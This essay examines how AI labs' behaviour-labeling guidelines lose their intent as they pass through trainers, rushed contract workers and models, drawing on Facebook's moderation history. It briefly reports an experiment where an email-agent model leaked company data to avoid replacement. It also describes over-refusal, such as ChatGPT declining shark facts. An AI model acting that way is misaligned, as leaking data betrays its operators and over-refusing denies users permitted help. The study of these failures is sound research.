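How the written text reaches workers is much harder to see. The main evidence on training comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The researchers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, and a union helped run the study, so dissatisfied workers are probably overrepresented.

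Only 15 percent called their training highly effective, while 36 percent said it was not effective. About 83 percent said that at least once a month they had to do tasks nobody had properly trained them for. A Telus worker said his training covered simple tasks but not complicated ones. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had almost no training and relied on Google Docs that didn't cover the range of AI responses she or her colleagues had to rate.

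Mercor gave Katya even less time to prepare. After the client canceled her first project, Mercor sent her another offer on a Sunday evening, and its introductory video call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Her new job was to assess whether a chatbot had followed users' instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English. What sounds friendly to an American might sound childish or rude to them, and a short call could hardly have prepared her to judge which tone suited them.

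In these accounts, raters describe getting too little training, not training that passed on a mistake. Too little training may lead only to random errors. Moderators in Phoenix could name the wrong or unauthorized rule that had spread, such as the test for choking images. The raters' complaints are less specific, so they give good reason to expect errors but little evidence of drift.

Workers also had few experienced colleagues to learn from. Respondents had typically been with their employer for a year, and only 21 percent had stayed for more than three.

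### Deciding against the clock

About 69 percent of the respondents had an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said the company would pay for only five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video might last three hours. A former Outlier worker sometimes had five minutes to read a response as long as an essay, grade it and write feedback.

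Time limits like these could produce errors in one direction. Someone who has five minutes for a three-hour video will miss violations near the end but will rarely report one that isn't there. Similarly, a rater can see in a few seconds that an answer is polite and well organized, but checking its facts takes much longer. If many raters judge only what they can see quickly, the model will learn to sound good more reliably than it learns to be right. This is an inference from the working conditions, since the survey recorded workers' opinions of the time limits but not how the limits affected ratings.

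Google changed what a rating could mean by having raters judge tasks outside their expertise. Until late 2024, its instructions told GlobalLogic's raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)." Google then told them to stop skipping such tasks, according to internal guidance that TechCrunch saw and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarizes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say Google also encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. Android Authority thought the old rule was reasonable because it limited how much non-experts could steer the model in the wrong direction.

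Google changed this policy deliberately, so it wasn't drift, but the change could still have had effects that Google didn't want. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is clear, but not whether it is true, so a fluent wrong answer might get a good rating. The new rule has advantages, because a layperson's view of the parts they understand is useful, and raters had probably sometimes skipped tasks just because they were long. How well the rule worked depends on whether Google combined these partial ratings with an expert's.

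Raters' scores could have helped reveal unclear instructions, but many raters didn't understand the scores. Only 14 percent of survey respondents said their employer had made completely clear how it measured good work. The GlobalLogic worker in Texas said she and her colleagues had to reach 97 percent accuracy, which is stricter than Facebook's target in Phoenix. Telus gave its raters quality control tasks every week.

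A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. When workers appealed such decisions, managers sometimes told them that "it's a numbers game" and that more good work would raise their average. As a result, nobody finds out whether the expert or the reviewer had understood the guideline, though this approach may be efficient and one disputed task hardly affects a large average. In Phoenix, by contrast, a few such disputes reached Facebook.

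Some of OpenAI's contractors judge whether other contractors have cheated by using AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a follow-up to Cox's first article, quotes their instructions: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." Explaining would help cheaters avoid detection, but without an explanation, a wrongly suspected contractor won't learn what looked suspicious. Reviewers and other contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer was usually yes. The instructions sensibly tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than one clue, but a group that usually answers yes could come to accept weaker evidence over time.

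The cheating itself might cause drift. When a worker asks a chatbot to grade a response, the label reflects the chatbot's interpretation of the guideline. Workers who use the same chatbot would tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal them. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, and another admitted to using AI. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit this and that it immediately removes workers once it confirms they have done it. Nobody has said how many of these labels reached a model.

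Other bad labels are less likely to shift a model's behavior. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the company as a principal, who pays for the work, and the annotator as an agent, who knows more about how carefully it was done. It assumes no ill will and says poor labels often come from exhaustion or lack of expertise. But one contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted it mattered much, because hundreds of other people rated prompts too. They are probably right, since random choices add noise, and one saboteur among hundreds would have little effect and would stand out in any check of agreement.

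### Instructions that keep changing

AI labeling instructions change quickly. An AI fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often seemed thrown together and went through three or four revisions in a row, which wasted hundreds of hours of work. The worker guessed that bad instructions caused 75 percent of poor or unusable work. One person's guess is weak evidence for the number, but it fits the finding in *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) that the practices of clients who commission data work undermine the quality of the data.

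Because the rules change often, some workers will probably apply a version that the lab has already replaced, as moderators in Phoenix did when an old post appeared at the top of their feed. Surge seems to have expected this. Its guide was called "Updated Safety Guidance," and most of its changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. The introduction warned workers that if they kept marking responses unsafe that they personally thought were fine, they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it." If workers had kept applying the older, stricter rules, their labels would all have erred towards refusing.

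Under the warning, a worker's own opinion is a useful check on how they read the rules, whereas Facebook taught moderators to set their opinions aside. But the warning applies only when workers are too strict. It doesn't help a worker who thinks a response is dangerous but finds that the rules allow it.

In June 2025 Business Insider found dozens of Scale AI's Google Docs open to the public, including confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI projects. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that outsiders could edit some of them. There is no sign that anyone altered an instruction, but workers would have had no reason to doubt a change that appeared in the official file.

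None of these cases resembles Facebook's outdated deck on Myanmar. This may be partly because of what was leaked. The New York Times could compare documents from many parts of Facebook, but Inc. had a single guide and Reuters a single set of standards, and reporters can rarely tell from one document that it contradicts a later decision.

### Measuring the gap

Labs have disagreed about how closely workers' judgments should match those of the labs' researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares the methods three labs used in 2022, as described in papers led by Ouyang at OpenAI, Bai at Anthropic and Glaese at DeepMind. OpenAI considered agreement with its researchers when it selected annotators. Anthropic instead chose annotators mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that diverse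 data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked set. DeepMind asked annotators whether a response broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice."

Each method deals with a different kind of error. A varied crowd reduces random error. Selecting workers for agreement makes the labels more consistent, but it brings them closer to the lab's intent only if the lab measures agreement with its own researchers. If the lab measures agreement among the workers, the selection favors the most common reading. Asking about one rule at a time helps show which rule workers misunderstand.

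Anthropic's method also complicates the idea of lost intent. If a lab hires thoughtful people because it wants to learn from their judgment, a label that surprises the researchers may be what the lab wanted. Intent is lost only when workers depart from a view they were meant to apply. Meta's standards and Surge's guide set out such a view, since both specified what workers should treat as acceptable. OpenAI's request for appropriate warmth falls somewhere between learning from workers' judgment and giving them a view to apply.

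A lab could measure how much of a guideline's intent is lost by mixing responses that the guideline's writers have already judged into the workers' tasks, then comparing the two sets of judgments. Facebook could have added the same test to its audits, and its Ground Truth queue did part of this by giving one post to several moderators. Labs may well make such comparisons internally, but no results appear in the leaked instructions or the workers' accounts. One comparison would reveal a gap, but the lab would have to repeat it under the same guideline to learn whether the gap was growing.

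## Which lessons carry over to AI behavior labeling, and which do not

Facebook's experience is a good guide to AI labeling only if the two resemble each other in the ways that caused the trouble. The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Some of the intent behind Facebook's policies never reached moderators' decisions.
2. This happened because of how the company arranged the work, not because of anything peculiar to social media posts.
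3. AI labs arrange behavior labeling in much the same way.
4. Nothing later in AI training restores the lost intent.

If all four are true, models will learn things that the authors of the guidelines never meant to teach them.

### Whether the causes were peculiar to moderation

Facebook admitted that it had mislaid its guidance on prisoners and that an outdated slide deck on Myanmar was in circulation. The public record consists mostly of failures, so Facebook may have lost very little of the intent behind its policies overall. The argument holds even if such losses were rare, but AI labs can learn only what kinds of loss to look for from this precedent, not how much they will find.

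Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early guidelines and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, offers the better objection that the outsourcing arrangement was not the main problem. In a talk transcribed in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), he argued that people are bad at sorting content because they read the rules once, form a rough version of them, and use that until they get in trouble. At Facebook, he and his colleagues once asked twelve full-time employees, who had done the work for a year, to decide separately whether to report images as child sexual abuse. They agreed only about 40 percent of the time, though none of them worked for a vendor and nobody disputed the policy's purpose.

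That figure is less alarming than it sounds. Willner presumably meant that all twelve gave the same answer on 40 percent of the images. (He can't have meant that 40 percent of pairs agreed, because with twelve people and only two possible answers, at least about 45 percent of pairs must agree.) If so, each of them could have been right about 93 percent of the time, since 0.93¹² is about 0.42. Still, these were experienced employees judging a subject on which one would expect near-unanimity.

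Willner's explanation takes some of the blame off Facebook's vendors, but it doesn't help AI labs, because their labelers' memories are no better than anyone else's. He made this point himself, noting that labs steer models with collections of good and bad responses, which someone also has to sort.

Some of the loss did come from the nature of posts. If one user calls another an elephant, Willner said, a moderator can't tell whether the word means old, fat, wise or Republican without knowing the two people. A labeler usually sees the whole exchange between a user and a chatbot, so labs should expect fewer mistakes like leaving up a death threat because the moderator knew nothing about the couple's history.

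AI labs increasingly arrange the work differently from Facebook. They hire specialists for some projects, ask for workers' own judgment on others, and use models for some of the labeling. But many of the ordinary contractors who still do this work describe the same short time limits and difficulty asking the client what a rule means.

### The comparison with red-teaming

Red-teaming, which is related to labeling, means trying to provoke a model into bad responses so that its maker can prevent them. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare this work to content moderation and argue that AI companies are repeating the early history of social media. Companies in both industries worried about much the same harms, such as hate speech and self-harm, and learned about many of them from users' complaints and critical press coverage. Social media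 companies first relied on their own engineers, who often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies also began with their own staff and are now shifting some of the work to vendors, often overseas.

The essay draws on its authors' earlier research, not a new study of red teams, so it is more useful for identifying risks than for showing how often they occur. One of its examples is an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers both provoked a chatbot and judged whether its responses were harmful. Nondisclosure agreements may also stop red-teamers from raising problems publicly.

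Facebook's goal of getting moderators to agree does not suit red-teaming, because a red-teamer who thinks differently from everyone else may find a harm that nobody had listed. This is a good reason to involve outsiders, as the DEF CON hacking conference did in 2023, when more than 2,000 volunteers tested large language models. If everyone on a team has the same blind spot, auditors will have no record of the harm the team missed.

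Gillespie and colleagues also doubt that companies will ever fully automate this work, because it requires judgments about contested subjects on which public opinion keeps changing. Models may well become better than people at finding harmful responses, but someone would still have to decide which responses count as harmful, and a policy's intent comes from that decision.

### What happens to a mistake after labeling

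A moderator's wrong decision directly affects one post, whereas labels collectively shape how a model treats every similar request. A mistake that many labelers share can therefore have a much wider effect.

Labs can reduce careless errors by having several people label each task. Suppose five people choose between two answers, and each errs independently 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them err together, and the chance of that is

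10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. Now suppose that a trainer has taught all five the same wrong reading of one kind of case, which makes up 2 percent of the tasks. They still slip 10 percent of the time, but on those cases a slip produces the right answer.

| Cases | One labeler is wrong | The majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 10 percent | 0.9 percent |
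| Misread by everyone | 90 percent | 99.1 percent |
| All cases together | 11.6 percent | 2.8 percent |

Voting makes the labels much more accurate overall but slightly less accurate on the misread cases, because there it removes the answers that were right by accident. About 70 percent of the remaining errors come from that one misreading. The labelers agree with one another on those cases as often as on any others, so the lab can't detect the problem from their agreement rate.

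A model can also generalize incorrectly from correct labels. Willner recalled that when ChatGPT first came out, it wouldn't tell users facts about sharks. By his account, OpenAI had trained it not to help plan violence or describe it graphically, and the model also applied this restriction to dangerous animals. Content moderation has a version of this problem because platforms train software on moderators' decisions. Willner said that such software only copies the pattern of those decisions, including their faults.

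So training can add to the loss, but labs can correct it afterwards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a case at OpenAI in which some annotators, ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number. The annotators were presumably trying to help, but the number would have been useless to someone in another country. The researchers blame underspecified instructions and say that fixing such problems often requires expensive relabeling.

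OpenAI itself reported this case of lost intent. The case supports both sides of the argument, because OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem, but nothing in the training process would have fixed it for them.

Their remedy was to rely less on annotators. They divided the policy into small statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language, and had a model check each one. They used the results directly as a reward during training, partly because turning rules into labels and then into a reward model could lose some of the policy's content. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on human labels. But these statements are a lot like Willner's orange hats, because a refusal can contain an apology and no judgmental language and still not tell a suicidal person where to find help.

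A more direct way to restore lost intent is to teach the model what the policy is for. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy that had learned about affordability also preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

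Li and colleagues tested whether models working as email agents would do things like leak company data to avoid being replaced. One model did so 68 percent of the time. Training it on example conversations with written reasoning reduced the rate to 48 percent. When the researchers trained it first on documents explaining the intended behavior and then on examples, the rate fell to 5 percent.

This is strong evidence that later training can restore intent. But the conversations about cheese were consistent with both explanations, whereas labels based on a misreading contradict the policy. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would follow the explanation or the labels when they conflict. This probably depends on how many bad labels there are.

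OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the document. Changing the document can be reasonable if the model's behavior is better than what its writers intended. But it can also turn drift into official policy, so the people who approve the change need to know when they are doing this.

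The fourth premise is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that later training does not reliably remove a shared misreading unless someone at the lab finds it.

### Appeals, comparisons and published rules

Finding it may be harder than at Facebook, because Facebook users can appeal the removal of a post, but AI users can't appeal a label. An appeal led Facebook to discover that its guidance on prisoners was missing. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-down button and choose a reason such as "Not factually correct," but Gillespie and colleagues say it isn't clear how this feedback reaches the people who design the model. Some users also won't know that anything went wrong. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that people may not recognize when a model has manipulated them. Someone who gets a flattering answer may even click thumbs-up.

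A lab that finds a misreading can repair more of the damage than Facebook could. If it has kept its old tasks, it can find every task of the affected kind, have people relabel them, and retrain the model. Facebook couldn't even work out how many posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. But relabeling doesn't undo the conversations users have already had, and a lab can't recall a model whose weights it has released.

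Many AI behavior labels are comparisons between two responses, while moderators mostly make yes-or-no decisions. Comparisons protect labs from one kind of drift. If all moderators gradually become stricter, Facebook removes more posts, but labelers who all become stricter by the same amount still prefer the same response in each pair. However, a comparison doesn't record why one response won, whereas Facebook's moderators had to choose a reason from a menu. If labelers prefer a response that has a hotline number and a kind tone, the lab can't tell from the label which of the two they liked.

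Publishing the rules makes some mistakes easier to spot. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises to be transparent with users about the important rules behind its models' behavior and the reasons for them. If Facebook had published its exception for discussing prisoners, users could have pointed out that the company was ignoring it. Outsiders have already used labs' documents in this way. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, focusing on those whose makers had published such documents, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent and did worse on some important subjects, including political manipulation.

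But a public document can't reveal a mistake in the instructions that labelers actually use. OpenAI says the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction. Facebook had already published its Community Standards when its moderators were using the wrong slide deck on Myanmar.

### Models that apply the policy themselves

The largest difference from Facebook's early years is that a model can now apply a written policy directly, without a vendor or trainer in between. Willner thinks this will transform moderation. Soon after he got access to GPT-4 at OpenAI, he and a few engineers had it following a written policy, and its decisions matched his own more than 90 percent of the time. A model doesn't get bored or forget the rules, and its mistakes persist long enough to be studied. Human moderators' mistakes are harder to study because the people making them leave, after about nine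 months on average on the outsourced safety teams at Airbnb, where Willner had also worked.

He also expects policies to improve. Facebook's rule-writers had to guess how moderators would react to a sentence, then wait a long time to find out. He compared this guessing to astrology. With a model, rule-writers can change the sentence and see the new decisions at once.

Willner now sells a product based on this idea. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to interpret whatever policy it is given rather than memorize one. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) says that a company can now change what the model does by editing a document instead of waiting weeks or months for people to relabel data. The hard part then becomes writing a document that accurately expresses what the company means. He concedes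 that the method doesn't suit highly subjective categories, and that leading general-purpose models tend to follow their own safety training whatever policy they are given.

That last weakness could cause drift. For example, a policy might allow frank medical advice while a cautious model keeps marking it as unsafe. If the same model made every decision, the errors would all go in one direction.

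Independent tests support part of Willner's case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the public rules of the social network Bluesky and detailed rules from a company that supplies its automated moderation. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67 percent of the violations, while Bluesky's own system found 12 percent. But the researchers judged 45 percent of the posts Gemini flagged to be harmless, and none of those flagged by Bluesky's system. Only about 27 of the posts broke the rules, so these figures are rough. The researchers also labeled the posts themselves, so the test measures agreement with their reading of the policy, not with Bluesky's intent.

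The models also used the policy selectively. Majumdar and colleagues asked two of them to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though many of those rules may not have applied. Their disagreements are clearer evidence of selective use. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the model that called it rude tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the other tended to cite the exceptions. Human moderators who remember a rule but not its exceptions would disagree in the same way with those who remember both.

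Models disagree much more about policies that resemble standards. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution and asked five models whether responses complied with them. For 20 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half the cases. One of the principles with the most disagreement required a response to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, which gives very little guidance on how to answer an ordinary question.

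Telling the models how to interpret a principle, for instance narrowly or according to its broad purpose, usually reduced the disagreement. He et al. also found that all five models leaned towards broad readings by default. If the person who wrote a principle meant it narrowly, the models would tend to make the same mistake, and a vote among them would hide it.

OpenAI's Model Spec is far more detailed, but models still interpret it differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed 68 to 77 percent of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4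 Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues chose requests that set one value against another, so the models would presumably agree more often about everyday requests. Newer models may also agree more often. But if the people who wrote a rule never decided whether an omission counts as inaccurate, even a more capable model can't find the answer in the text. OpenAI similarly says that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. In its own tests, OpenAI adds a short note to each prompt that defines compliance for that prompt, because grading is less accurate with the Spec alone. A person writes or checks each note.

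These disagreements are useful to the people who write the rules. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) turns them into a score by giving raters a set of concrete cases and averaging how much they disagree about what the policy requires. A lab could run such a test before any labeler sees a new guideline. A low score wouldn't prove the guideline was good, since raters can agree on a reading its writers never intended.

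Using models in this way largely removes the mistakes that came from trainers and from tired or hurried workers, but not mistakes in the policy itself. A model that followed Facebook's old hate speech rules perfectly would still have protected white men but not black children.

### Five precautions and what they cost

Labs could guard against the failures at Facebook in several ways, and each can be tested.

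One lesson that carries over is to keep a single dated version of the guidelines and record which version each labeler used. Facebook had no master copy, which is how a slide deck could go on protecting Ma Ba Tha after the company had banned the group. A lab can check whether labelers follow the current text by slipping in tasks whose correct answer changed in the latest revision and counting the days until their answers change. It can also use the version records to find which labels to redo. The main drawback is delay, because one person or team has to approve every change, even an urgent one. Each revision also leaves the lab with old labels to check or throw away.

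Labs should also give the reason for each rule next to it. The team leader in Phoenix who invented the test for choking images had no rule to follow and apparently no explanation of what Facebook was trying to prevent. The best evidence that reasons help comes from models. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a document containing the same five rules. After learning the bare rules, one model misinterpreted them to justify harmful actions 20 percent of the time. Adding more detailed subrules reduced this to 12 percent, and adding explanations of about the same length instead of subrules reduced it to 2 percent.

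Guidelines need detailed rules as well as reasons. In the Bluesky test, detailed rules improved every model's decisions, while reasons helped mainly one family of models. Sorting ordinary posts requires knowing exactly what the rules cover, while reasons matter more when a case falls outside them. To see whether reasons help people, a lab could give reasons to half of its labelers, then test everyone on cases where following a rule literally would defeat its purpose. Detail and reasons both make guidelines longer to read, and Willner thinks moderators can use only five or six pages. Labelers who weigh reasons for themselves will probably also agree less often.

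The most valuable precaution is probably to have the people who wrote the policy label a set of test cases themselves. Those labels would expose misreadings that labelers and auditors share, which the audits in Phoenix could not. Mu and colleagues did something similar when they labeled 518 responses by hand to check their grading model. The largest version of that model was correct about 94 percent of the time, and the smallest only 44 percent.

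Such a set should include many difficult cases. If labelers misread a kind of case that makes up 2 percent of tasks, a random sample of 500 would contain only about ten examples. With 30 examples, labelers who make mistakes 10 percent of the time would get about 27 right if they understood the rule and about three if they took it to mean the opposite. At three minutes each, 518 labels take one author about 26 hours. A second author should also label the set, because the authors may disagree, and the lab needs new cases regularly so that workers can't share the answers.

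Labelers also need a protected way to ask the people who write the guidelines questions without going through the vendor. Cognizant's managers discouraged questions because they didn't want to annoy Facebook, and Google's Bard raters could only leave a comment. A lab could test its system by putting two contradictory instructions in a practice task and measuring how many workers report the conflict, and how soon. It should also be suspicious if workers at a site never ask anything. If 1,000 labelers each asked one question a week and each answer took five minutes, the lab would need about two full-time people to reply. Vendors may dislike the arrangement, so the contract would have to bar them from punishing workers for using it.

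Labs should keep a record of the rulings that team leaders make when the guidelines don't settle a case. If Facebook had kept one, the policy team could have seen the choking test and adopted or replaced it. To check that the record is complete, a lab can give the same difficult tasks to several sites. If the answers differ and no recorded ruling explains why, someone is probably using an unwritten rule.

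Models can also use a record of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini did about as well with well-chosen past decisions as with written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that follows policy changes when people edit its library of past cases, with no retraining. But using past decisions roughly tripled the cost and time for the leading models in the Bluesky test. Policy writers also have to review new rulings and delete any that a later policy has overturned. Otherwise, the record could spread one team leader's mistake to every site.
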